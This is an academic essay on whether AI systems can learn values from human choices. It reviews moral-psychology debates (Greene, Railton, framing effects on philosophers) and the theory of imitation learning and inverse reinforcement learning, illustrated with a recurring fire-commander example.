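In a 2014 article, Joshua Greene argues that intuitions, as fast, automatic responses, can draw on only three sources of information, all of which depend on somebody's trial and error. People may inherit the information genetically, as with a fear of snakes; pick it up from their culture, as with a fear of guns in someone no gun has ever harmed; or learn it themselves, as children do when they touch a hot stove. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) sets out Greene's argument step by step.

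Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, adds that trial and error produces good intuitions only when the learner has good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases that represent the problems the learner will face later. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but probably not for ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is a source of feedback whose values match the learner's. A fishing instructor has to know which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether the learner wants to eat them, sell them or enjoy the struggle.

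Greene then argues that people have too little experience with many important moral problems, including climate change, global terrorism and global poverty. He says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about such problems, so they should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. But reasoning could still be a poor guide to these problems, even if it is better than instinct.

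### The rat that keeps pressing the lever

Greene explains the difference between intuition and reasoning using two kinds of learning studied in computer science. In model-free learning, the learner attaches a value directly to an action in a situation. A rat that turns right out of a red room and finds cheese will feel an urge to turn right the next time it is there. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding, so the rat can learn which way to turn in the room that leads to it, and eventually find its way through a maze by habit.

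In model-based learning, the rat builds a map of the maze and uses it to plan a route to the cheese. If someone blocks the usual path, this rat can look for another one, while the rat that learned by habit may have to start again, hindered by its old habits. But a map takes more memory and computation, and each step of planning is another chance to make a mistake, so habit is often better in a maze that never changes.

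In one well-known experiment, researchers kept a rat hungry and trained it to press a lever for food. They then took it out, let it eat until it no longer wanted food, and put it back. Under some conditions, the rat kept pressing. It had learned to value pressing the lever without linking that value to the food. Greene also cites evidence that rats with long training are slower to give up food that has begun to make them ill.

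An AI that imitated this rat would learn to press the lever, and it couldn't tell from the recorded presses that they no longer served a purpose. Choosing demonstrators for their long practice carries this risk, because practice can make an action depend less on the reason for it.

Greene thinks that many moral intuitions work like the lever. People learn that violence hurts its victims and brings punishment, until violent acts feel wrong in themselves. He applies this to two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove of pushing him.

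In the footbridge case, an act of violence will by stipulation have the best possible result, the reverse of what people have learned to expect from violence. Greene therefore likens the horror of pushing the man to the urge to press the lever after a large meal. Many philosophers instead take their own horror as evidence against consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions ultimately matter.

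Greene illustrates bad training with another rat, whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. This rat has plenty of experience and its world has not changed, but its sense of reward is wrong. Planning won't help unless the rat can add the poison to its model. Greene sees a similar problem in human groups. People learn to get along with those around them, and may be rewarded for sharing the group's prejudices. If so, more judgments from the same group would give an AI more examples of the same mistake.

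### Railton's lawyer

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, defends moral intuition against the view that it consists of automatic, push-button reactions. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system is a flexible learning system. His main example, which Greene retells, is a fictional lawyer defending a client charged with murder. She has presented very strong evidence in her usual detached, meticulous style, but senses that she is losing the jury. The feeling grows until she abandons that style, speaks from conviction and wins.

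Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people, in court and elsewhere, though she only dimly understood the significance of that experience. It wasn't a reflex, because what she felt she should do was unlike what she normally did. Nor could she have got it just by reasoning from the facts in front of her. A record of her explicit reasoning would have left out much of what she knew.

Railton similarly defends people who condemn something without being able to say why. In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once, using contraception, and it does them no harm. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to justify their verdict. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that a good outcome doesn't make the risk sensible. Designers who discard every judgment that comes without a good explanation might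 therefore discard some sound ones.

Intuitions can also improve. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage largely through sympathy for gay relatives, friends and colleagues. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay people are often born into families that are hostile to them, whereas racially prejudiced parents do not unexpectedly have a child of another race.

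Greene says that he and Railton have no fundamental disagreement about what learned intuitions can and cannot do. Railton acknowledges that "statistical learning and empathy are not magic", and that biased or unrepresentative experience will produce biased or unrepresentative responses. But Railton mostly stresses how much intuitions can learn, while Greene is more concerned with controversies and strange cases, where he expects intuitions to fail often.

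Greene also distinguishes how an intuition forms from how it operates. Someone may acquire an intuition through years of flexible learning, but they can't change it at the moment of decision. They can overrule their horror at pushing the man, for example, but they will still feel it.

He then changes the story of the trial so that the prosecutor is even more sensitive to the jury's feelings than the defence lawyer, and uses this skill to stir up their prejudices and get an innocent man convicted. Both lawyers learned from good feedback, but it taught them what persuades juries rather than what is just. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* concludes more generally that philosophers still have to give reasons for trusting their intuitions, however sophisticated the learning behind them.

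### Telling which problems are unfamiliar

Dale thinks Greene's argument fails because nobody can define "unfamiliar" well enough to use it. Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is driving a car for the first time, but a new driver can already judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can presumably teach them something about cars. No two decisions are exactly alike, though, so every problem is also partly new.

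Dale considers calling a problem unfamiliar if it combines familiar parts in a new way and takes a certain amount of conscious effort, but finds no convincing way to set that amount. Familiarity also varies from person to person. The daughter of two climate scientists may have thought about climate change since childhood, while her friend has hardly considered it. Greene could tell each person to judge how familiar a problem is to them, but people are not good at observing their own minds.

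These objections show that no sharp line separates familiar problems from unfamiliar ones, but the two can still differ. A commander's experience is a better guide to a three-storey house than to a skyscraper, even if nobody can say at which floor it stops being useful. Greene's advice could be revised to give intuition less weight as cases become less like those that formed it. Dale's criticism is more serious for a designer who wants a system to sort moral problems into two groups and treat them differently.

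The philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues in *Cognitive Miracles* that we usually can't tell whether people have enough experience with a problem without knowing how their intuition about it works. Our ancestors did not evolve to play chess or watch cartoons. Yet chess experts play partly by fast recognition, and somebody who has never seen a cartoon can follow the moving shapes at once, because the principles behind our quick sense of how objects move also apply to drawings.

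*Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, also by Butterfill, notes that fast mental processes in other areas have built-in limits that expertise does not remove. Moral intuition might have similar limits, so even an ordinary-looking case could be beyond it. The footbridge case is bizarre but has familiar components, since most people know what it is like to be betrayed or used, or to have no good option. To show that intuition can handle it, we would have to identify all the important components and check that combining them adds nothing new. Experience of each component separately would not be enough, as with a strong wind and an open house.

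Butterfill suggests two ways to apply Greene's advice without knowing exactly which problems are unfamiliar. One is Hogarth's rule to trust an intuition when past experience is representative of the present case and came with plenty of valid feedback. This is good advice for predicting a collapse, but it is less helpful for deciding how much danger a crew should accept, because valid feedback on that decision is missing.

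The other is Greene's proposal to treat disagreement as a warning. If two people know the same facts but disagree about what to do, at least one of them probably has a faulty intuition. Neither can show whose intuition is faulty, so both should be cautious. Dale objects that people also disagree about familiar problems. Greene also goes too far when he says conflicting moral intuitions must be wrong at least half the time. That is true of two people who contradict each other, but if nine out of ten people agree, perhaps only one is wrong.

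Disagreement is still a cheap and useful alarm, although agreement proves little among people who had the same bad training.

### Reasons that also begin with intuitions

One objection to Greene's advice to reason is that reasoning needs a starting point. In the footbridge case, the only thing opposing the intuition that pushing is wrong seems to be another intuition, that it is better to save more lives.

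Greene accepts that every moral judgment depends on some basic claim about what is valuable. But he replies that the horror of pushing someone is a response to a type of action, while the belief that more lives are better than fewer concerns a goal. Someone with a goal can work out which action serves it, even in a situation nobody has met before.

This explains well why goals can guide people in more situations than habits can, but it doesn't show that the goal is right. Greene's poisoned rat could plan perfectly for the wrong goal. "Save as many people as possible" gives an answer at any fire. Someone who objects that a fire service must not order six people to a probable death may have calculated correctly but think that firefighters have rights that saving more people does not override.

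Greene suspects that philosophers who defend such rights mostly look for principles to fit the intuitions they already have. His example is the doctrine of double effect, according to which harm that somebody intends, as a means or an end, is harder to justify than harm they merely foresee. The doctrine fits most people's verdicts on the two trolley cases, and Greene thinks it has no other support.

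Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, answers that philosophers have offered other support for the doctrine. Warren Quinn argued that a person who harms somebody as a means treats the victim as material for their own plans, which is especially inappropriate among free and equal people. For Lott, whether the doctrine is justified depends on whether this argument or a better one succeeds, wherever the original intuition came from. He accepts that psychology can show when an influence that people themselves consider irrelevant has affected their judgment.

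Greene's case for consequentialism also depends on a claim that people reach consequence-based verdicts mainly by reasoning and duty-based verdicts mainly by emotion. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, dispute this using a model that separates three influences on a verdict: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). For an act that a norm forbids but that would do more good than harm, the model gives

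P(approving the act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If the act would do more harm than good, the first term of the formula, C, drops out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5. People then approve of 51 per cent of the beneficial acts and 21 per cent of the harmful ones. If approval of the beneficial acts later falls to 43 per cent, people may care less about consequences (C has fallen to 0.18) or be more reluctant to act at all (I has risen to 0.7). Both explanations fit the trolley cases equally well, but approval of the harmful acts rises to 25 per cent if C has fallen and drops to 13 per cent if I has risen.

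In experiments that used the model, people doing a distracting mental task became more reluctant to act but no less sensitive to consequences. Greater personal involvement in the act also made people more reluctant, and it made them less sensitive to norms. Neither result fits Greene's pairing of reasoning with consequences and emotion with duty. The results weaken his argument for consequentialism, but not his warning about intuitions that formed in a different kind of case. They also suggest caution in interpreting feedback, because a rater who rejects every plan to send a crew into the tower may be judging the danger or may simply be reluctant to approve any action.

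### Do moral philosophers judge better?

If reasoning about values is a skill, moral philosophers should have it. No outcome can show whether their verdicts are correct, but researchers can check whether irrelevant factors affect them. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people saw two moral problems influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics. People were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem alike if they saw the footbridge version first.

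Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether reflection would reduce philosophers' biases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They instructed half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

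Besides trolley cases, the participants judged problems that differed mainly in their wording. In one, a disease threatened 800 people. One programme would save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average. In earlier research, people tended to choose the safe programme when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths.

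Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than they affected those of the other academics. The instructions and the delay did not reduce these effects, and neither did already knowing the problems, having held a stable opinion about them, or claiming expertise on those specific issues.

A philosopher may spend months on an argument, so an experiment with a 15-second pause is weak evidence about philosophers' published work. The pause is closer to the conditions under which raters give feedback to an AI. If commanders had to choose between a plan that saves 50 of the 200 people in the tower and one with a one-in-four chance of saving them all, their choice might depend on whether the question mentioned survivors or deaths. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn a preference that the commanders might not recognise as theirs.

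The order of the cases may even affect the principles that people state afterwards. In the 2012 study, it influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. This evidence is tentative, because order did not affect their view of a similar principle, and the other academics showed the reverse pattern. But it is a reason to collect a demonstrator's principles separately from their verdicts, and to check whether each stays the same when the order of the cases changes.

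Later results are slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann) reports a large online study of five such effects. Overall, the wording influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the largest effect and was the only one of the five that clearly influenced the philosophers.

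In another problem, a man could save five swimmers by luring a shark towards himself, but the shark would kill a fisherman on the way. Laypeople's approval depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' approval did not clearly depend on this. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for the philosophers, but acknowledge that the effect among laypeople would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. They also point out that nobody could have predicted without testing which problems the philosophers would handle better. A designer would have to test moral experts on each kind of problem before giving their feedback extra weight.

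### New exceptions to old rules

People may do better with the moral questions of ordinary life, where they often have to decide whether an unusual case is an exception to a rule. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and colleagues, studied one way people do this. It described a new fishing hook that would do no harm if one person used it but would ruin the fishing if many did. People were more likely to object to one person using the hook if many others also wanted to. They seemed to be asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook did.

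In *When rules are over-ruled* (2024), Levine and colleagues found that people sometimes judge whether someone may break a rule by considering what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain about it. Neither a fixed rule nor a simple sum of the outcomes explained these judgments.

This is some evidence against premise 3 as it applies to values. People could not have memorised an answer about an invented hook, but they judged it systematically, in a way they could also apply elsewhere. For example, firefighters and residents could ask what risks they would all accept if they had to agree on a rule before knowing who would be in the tower. But the experiments show how people extend their moral ideas, not whether they do so correctly. The method also needs a settled list of the people affected, so it would be of little help with the uploaded mind in the burning computer, where the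 question is whether that mind belongs on the list.

### Mistakes about consequences and disagreements about values

Two commanders may give opposite orders because they expect different results or because they want different things. Suppose a crew of six can save 20 people if the floors hold, but will die without saving anyone if they collapse. Let p be the probability of collapse and w the weight that a commander gives to a firefighter's life compared with a resident's. A commander who simply weighs expected deaths will send the crew if

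20 × (1 − p) > 6 × w × p

Suppose both commanders value all lives equally, so w is 1. One thinks the risk of collapse is 10 per cent and sends the crew, and the other thinks it is 90 per cent and does not. If an engineer convinces both that the risk is 60 per cent, they will both send the crew. They disagreed about how likely the steel was to fail, so someone who understood steel could resolve the disagreement.

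Suppose one commander has a w of 1 and the other a w of 5, perhaps because the second feels a special duty to the people under their command. At a 10 per cent risk, both send the crew, and they may have agreed at every fire they have fought. At 60 per cent, the first still sends the crew and the second does not. The engineer's information revealed a disagreement that already existed, and more information about steel will not resolve it.

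If a designer averaged the two weights as a compromise, the result would be 3, and the system would hold the crew back, just as the second commander would. It would be more informative to tell both commanders that, at a 60 per cent risk, the order depends on whether a firefighter's life should count for more than about 2.2 times a resident's. They might still disagree, and one of them might reject the whole calculation because it ignores the crew's consent.

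## What recorded choices settle about new situations

Premise 4 is that a learner can take from demonstrations only what the demonstrators' choices settle. Researchers can test this premise more precisely than the premises about people, because they can describe a learner exactly and prove what a given set of records does and does not determine.

### How small errors grow

Suppose an imitator controls a firefighting robot for 100 steps. In the situations the demonstrator recorded, it picks the wrong action 1 per cent of the time on average. It loses one point for each step that goes wrong, so it can lose at most 100 points.

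Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps, then

imitator's loss ≤ demonstrator's loss + ε × T²

For the robot, the last term is 0.01 × 100², or 100. This guarantees nothing, because the robot could lose at most 100 points even if it did everything wrong.

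The bound is so weak because an average error rate doesn't show which steps the robot gets wrong. A robot that always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right also has an error rate of 1 per cent. If its first mistake takes it through a door that locks behind it, it may spend the remaining steps in rooms the demonstrator never entered and get every step wrong. If the robot is instead equally likely to err at every step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. If it can never recover from a mistake, it loses about 37 points on average.

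A milder version of Ross and Bagnell's mathematical worst case appears in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a computer to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more of a human expert's laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one because it had no example of how to get away.

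DAGGER, the algorithm that asks an expert for the right action in situations the learner has reached, dealt with both problems. After 15 rounds of correction, the kart no longer fell off. The mathematics also improves. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself, then

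imitator's loss ≤ demonstrator's loss + u × T × ε

When u is 1, the last term falls from 100 to 1. DAGGER's own guarantee adds a constant to this. It also requires enough rounds of correction and a model that can achieve a low error rate across all the situations the learner visits. *Physical AI* points out that such bounds depend on these assumptions and do not guarantee good performance from limited data.

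The assumption about u is the most doubtful one in a fire. A kart that drifts towards the edge can steer back, but a crew under a collapsed floor can't undo the order that sent them there. If one wrong order can spoil every later step, u is about 100 and the bound returns to its original value. The expert may also find it hard to supply corrections. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes a robot oscillate, which is why one variant lets the expert decide when to take over.

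Both bounds also compare the imitator with the demonstrator, not with the best possible action. If a commander would lose 60 points in the skyscraper fire, a perfect imitator would lose 60 as well.

### When longer tasks are no harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone does not always get much harder as tasks get longer, although many researchers had concluded from the T² bound that it must. The paper studied imitators that learn by minimising the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to what the demonstrator did. This is already the standard way to train language models.

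Their proof considers whole recordings instead of single steps, using the chance that the imitator and the demonstrator differ at least once during a task. Both face the same situations until they first differ, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and researchers can estimate it from the demonstrator's recordings. A robot that always gets the first step wrong differs from the demonstrator in every recording, so a few recordings would reveal the problem even though its average error rate per step is low.

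If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ

extra loss ≤ 8 × R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total loss, N is the number of policies the learner is choosing between, and n is the number of recordings. If a task's only result is success or failure, R is 1. Then, with a million candidate policies and 1,400 recordings, we can be 95 per cent confident that the imitator fails at most about 10 percentage points more often than the demonstrator. The formula does not include the number of steps. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse.

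This result has conditions too. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly, and the learner must use what it has learned at every step instead of learning each step separately. Later papers have examined what happens when conditions like these fail.

- **The model can't represent the demonstrator.** Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that errors then do grow with the length of the task. A more robust form of the training can slow this growth, but no method that just predicts the next step can avoid it.
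- **The actions are continuous.** A robot choosing a steering angle will never match the demonstrator's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance.
- **The demonstrator makes random slips.** If a demonstrator slips at 10 per cent of steps, only about 1 in 38,000 recordings of 100 steps contains no slip. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, proved that a learner with only recordings may need exponentially more of them as the task gets longer if it is to match what the demonstrator would have done without slipping.

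In their proof for continuous actions, which is also relevant to premise 4, Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are too similar for the learner to tell which system it is in. The corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other, so the learner will fail in one of them whatever it does. Reward inference has the same problem if the learner can't try anything out. Simple imitation does work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Robots can also do better by committing to several actions at a time, one of the remedies that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines.

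Corrections solve the problem of random slips because, when the learner chooses the path and the expert only comments on it, the expert's slips no longer determine the rest of the path. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems and on sums in which the teacher's steps were wrong up to 20 per cent of the time. Correction clearly beat learning from recordings when the teacher was unreliable. But correction works because random slips differ from one answer to the next, so it would not remove an error that all the commanders share.

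Foster and colleagues' guarantee also applies only if the imitator acts in the environment where the recordings were made. Recordings of ten thousand house fires could show that a system will do nearly as well as a commander at the next house fire, however long it lasts, but they would not guarantee anything about how it would do at the tower.

### Why a reward of zero fits everything

Reward inference offers a way to go further, because a goal can apply in a building that no demonstrator has entered. The difficulty is finding the right goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the condition that a reward function has to satisfy to explain a demonstrator's behaviour. In words, the demonstrator must never be able to do better by choosing a different action. In symbols, for every situation s that the demonstrator visits and every available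 action a,

Q(s, demonstrator's action) ≥ Q(s, a)

where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′))

R is the reward for the action itself, and s′ is the situation that follows. V(s′) is the total reward from then on if the demonstrator carries on as usual, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If R is zero for every action in every situation, then V and Q are also zero everywhere, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. A commander who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any other order to the one they gave. A reward of zero is therefore consistent with every record, but it gives no guidance in the tower or anywhere else.

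Designers can easily exclude this answer, but they will still have many others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit when the demonstrator has visited every situation:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′)) + A(s, a)

V can be any set of numbers, one for each situation. A is zero for the action the demonstrator took and can be zero or any negative number for the others. In a small problem with 10 situations and 5 actions in each, 10 numbers can take any value and another 40 can take any value that isn't positive. If the demonstrator never visited some situations, the rewards there can be anything.

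Some of these alternatives are plausible. Perhaps the commanders value each resident who gets outside at 10 points, or perhaps they value reaching a resident at 5 points and getting them outside at another 5. If crews at house fires can always bring out the people they reach, both rewards give 10 points per rescue and lead to the same orders. In the tower, crews might be able to reach people on the upper floors but have no way to bring them down. The first reward then gives no reason to send crews up, while the second gives 5 points for each person they reach.

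### Smoke without structural weakness

A simpler example, with only two features, shows what kind of experience is missing. Suppose commanders weigh up an attack on a fire as follows:

score = people saved − a × smoke − b × weakness

Suppose fire commanders score each house fire by taking the number of people they could save, subtracting a if the building is full of heavy smoke, and subtracting b if the structure is weak. They send a crew in if the score is above zero. In every house fire on record, heavy smoke and structural weakness occurred together. When both were present, the commanders sent a crew in if they could save more than four people and held back if they could save fewer. So a + b = 4, but we can't tell how much of the 4 is due to smoke and how much to weakness.

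The table shows the scores for an attack that would save three people.

| Weights | House with smoke and weakness | Weak building with little smoke | Sound building with heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | −1, hold back | 3, attack | −1, hold back |
| a = 2, b = 2 | −1, hold back | 1, attack | 1, attack |
| a = 0, b = 4 | −1, hold back | −1, hold back | 3, attack |

All three rows match every house fire, but they give different answers for the other two buildings. The skyscraper fire looks small and produces little smoke, but the structure is weak because its steel is bare. A system that settled on the first row would treat smoke as the danger and send the crew in. Another thousand house fires would not show which row is right, since each would only confirm the sum.

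The general condition is that the new comparison must be a combination of comparisons the learner has already seen. For each recorded choice, let d be the features of the chosen plan minus the features of the rejected one, and let w be the list of weights. The choice shows that w·d ≥ 0, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The records settle a new comparison if

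d(new) = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

with none of the multipliers c below zero. The new comparison is then a sum of things that can't be negative, so it can't be negative either.

Suppose a commander kept a crew out of a smoky, weak house where three people could have been saved. If a is the number of people saved that would offset the risk from smoke, and b the number that would offset the risk from a weak structure, then a + b is at least 3. The same commander once sent a crew into a smoky but sound building to save one person, so a is at most 1 and b is at least 2. The records include no weak building with little smoke, but we can infer that the commander would not send a crew into one to save fewer than two people.

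The direction of the second choice matters. If the commander had held back from the smoky, sound building, the records would not settle the new case, even though they would contain a fire that separated the two features. We would know only that a is at least 1, and the weight on weakness could still be zero as long as a was 3 or more.

This reasoning assumes that the score is a weighted sum, that everyone agrees on its features, and that the commander applies it without error. If smoke and weakness interact, as a strong wind and an open house do, the learner also needs choices from which it can infer the interaction. If nobody recorded the state of the steel, the learner can't infer how much it matters from any combination of recorded choices.

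### Different buildings and several experts

The trouble comes from features that always occur together, so designers can reduce it by collecting choices from buildings where those features occur separately. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh analysed this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), letting the learner choose the environments in which it observed the demonstrator. When the learner could set up any environment with the same situations and actions, it needed only a fairly small number of them to recover the reward as fully as behaviour ever allows. Designers have much less freedom in practice, but they can still pick the most informative environment from those available.

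Paul Rolland and colleagues considered several experts instead, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The experts share one reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Rolland and colleagues found a condition that researchers can check in advance to see whether the experts differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Even if they don't, their behaviour may still provide enough information to plan well in a particular new environment.

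Ten commanders from the same city would probably fail such a test because they have all fought the same kinds of fire. Adding a commander who fights fires in steel warehouses would be more useful. But the analysis assumes this commander wants the same things as the others. If the warehouse commander puts less weight on the safety of crews, a learner that attributes every difference in their orders to the buildings will infer the wrong reward.

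Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not be enough to determine the right reward for another. If the second environment allows a comparison that no combination of comparisons from the first can produce, some wrong reward function fits all the feedback from the first but gives the wrong answer in the second.

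They also compared kinds of feedback. With five queries for each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, since each one implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons did better, because a demonstration shows which option is best but not how the others rank. In a tower where the best option from house fires no longer exists, a system may need to know how the others rank.

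Larian and colleagues then designed a teaching method that chooses environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses the feedback to give in each. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 lava mazes, holding back a fifth of each for the final test. In the held-back grid worlds, the system acted as well as if it had known the true reward, whichever kind of feedback it had learned from. It came close in the held-back lava mazes. It did worse when it learned from the same amount of feedback in randomly chosen environments.

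With demonstrations, the method needed an average of only about four grid worlds and between five and six lava mazes. Random comparisons between paths were often uninformative in the mazes, because the two paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava. Emergency stops worked better there, since they tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava.

These results are encouraging for reward inference, but the teacher in the experiments was a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake, and all the environments shared the same features and weights. The results support collecting choices from fires in a few carefully selected buildings instead of many similar ones, much as varied practice helped the pilots. They don't show how to select the buildings when nobody knows which feature will matter.

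### Goals or mistakes

So far we have assumed that demonstrators always act in their own best interests. Real people make mistakes, and a learner that doesn't allow for mistakes may infer goals that nobody has.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. They ran two versions of reward inference on her behaviour. The first assumed that she planned sensibly apart from some random noise, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The second allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate comfort, as people who procrastinate often do, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

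Better predictions don't necessarily correct this kind of error. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that correctly identifies the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans might predict less accurately. A learner can also misjudge what people are able to do. If it wrongly assumes that a commander had a ladder long enough to reach the fourth floor, it may infer that the commander didn't want to save the people there.

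The second version of Alice's model worked because its designers had already guessed what kind of mistake she might be making. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply that guess, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever process turns the goal into actions. Consider three explanations of a commander who always withdraws crews from a house that is about to collapse:

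- The commander wants crews to live and plans well.
- The commander wants crews to die and plans as badly as possible, always choosing the action that serves this goal least.
- The commander wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

All three predict the same orders at every fire, so recording more orders cannot distinguish them. This problem is deeper than the one with smoke and weakness, because even demonstrations from every possible building would not solve it.

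Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. The first two explanations are almost equally simple, because putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner turns the first into the second. The third may be simpler than either, since it contains only the behaviour.

We reject the second explanation because of what we know about people, not because of anything in the record. We assume that people usually want to protect their colleagues, that they are fairly competent, and that some mistakes are more likely than others. These assumptions are reasonable, and a designer can build them into a system, but they have to come from somewhere other than the recorded choices.

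They also matter in much less absurd cases. Suppose the commander sends in the earlier crew of six, who could save 20 people, when the true probability of collapse is 80 per cent. If the commander knew this, the earlier formula puts w, the weight on a firefighter's life, below about 0.83, which means the commander values a firefighter's life less than a resident's. If the commander believed the probability was 10 per cent, w could be anything up to 30, so the same order is compatible with both indifference towards the crew and great concern for them.

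Written reasons would narrow this down, but a statement is also behaviour, so the learner still has to assume that the commander was sincere. That is much safer than assuming the commander was right about the steel.

### Choosing among the goals that fit

If the records fit several goals, a system still has to choose how to act. It could pick any one of the goals, which may turn out badly, or guard against the worst of them, which may make it too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose using the centroid, which is the average of all the rewards that fit the records, within limits that keep the average finite. They chose the limits so that no way of behaving starts out more probable than any other.

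If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the centroid gives that action 1 point and every other action 0 in the situations the demonstrator visited. The version that works from recorded data gives every action the same score in situations the demonstrator never visited.

The method looks for goals but ends up close to imitation. In a simulated grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the agent right. A system planning with the centroid tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions wherever it could, and behaved much like a system designed to mimic the demonstrator. At the tower, it would prefer an order only if that order led back to a situation like those on record. This supports premise 4 fairly strongly. If a learner has only the choices and treats all the goals that could explain them equally, it learns little more than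 what the demonstrators did.

A learner can get further only if it favours some goals over others before it sees the records. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gets this preference from a language model. A robot watches a person pack a paintbrush into a bag. The language model compares this demonstration with other things the robot might have done and describes the person's broader intent, such as packing art supplies. When new objects appear later, the model matches those that play the same role to the paintbrush, such as modelling clay but not a toothbrush. The robot then uses the reward it has already learned.

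Amin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the robot correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. The method did 20 per cent better than the best alternative on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and putting things away in a drawer, and 7 per cent better on the two easier ones, moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives included matching objects by appearance, matching them by name, and using the language model to match them without giving it the intent. The method also worked on a real robot arm.

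A similar system might do well on the problem of smoke and structural weakness. A language model can know from its training that crews wear breathing apparatus and that collapsing buildings kill them, so it could guess that the commanders were mainly worried about the structure, even though the records fit a worry about smoke equally well. The strong reading of premise 4, that ordinary choices fail to reveal the relevant goals, is often correct for a learner that has only the choices, but GIFT's learner also starts with a great deal of background knowledge.

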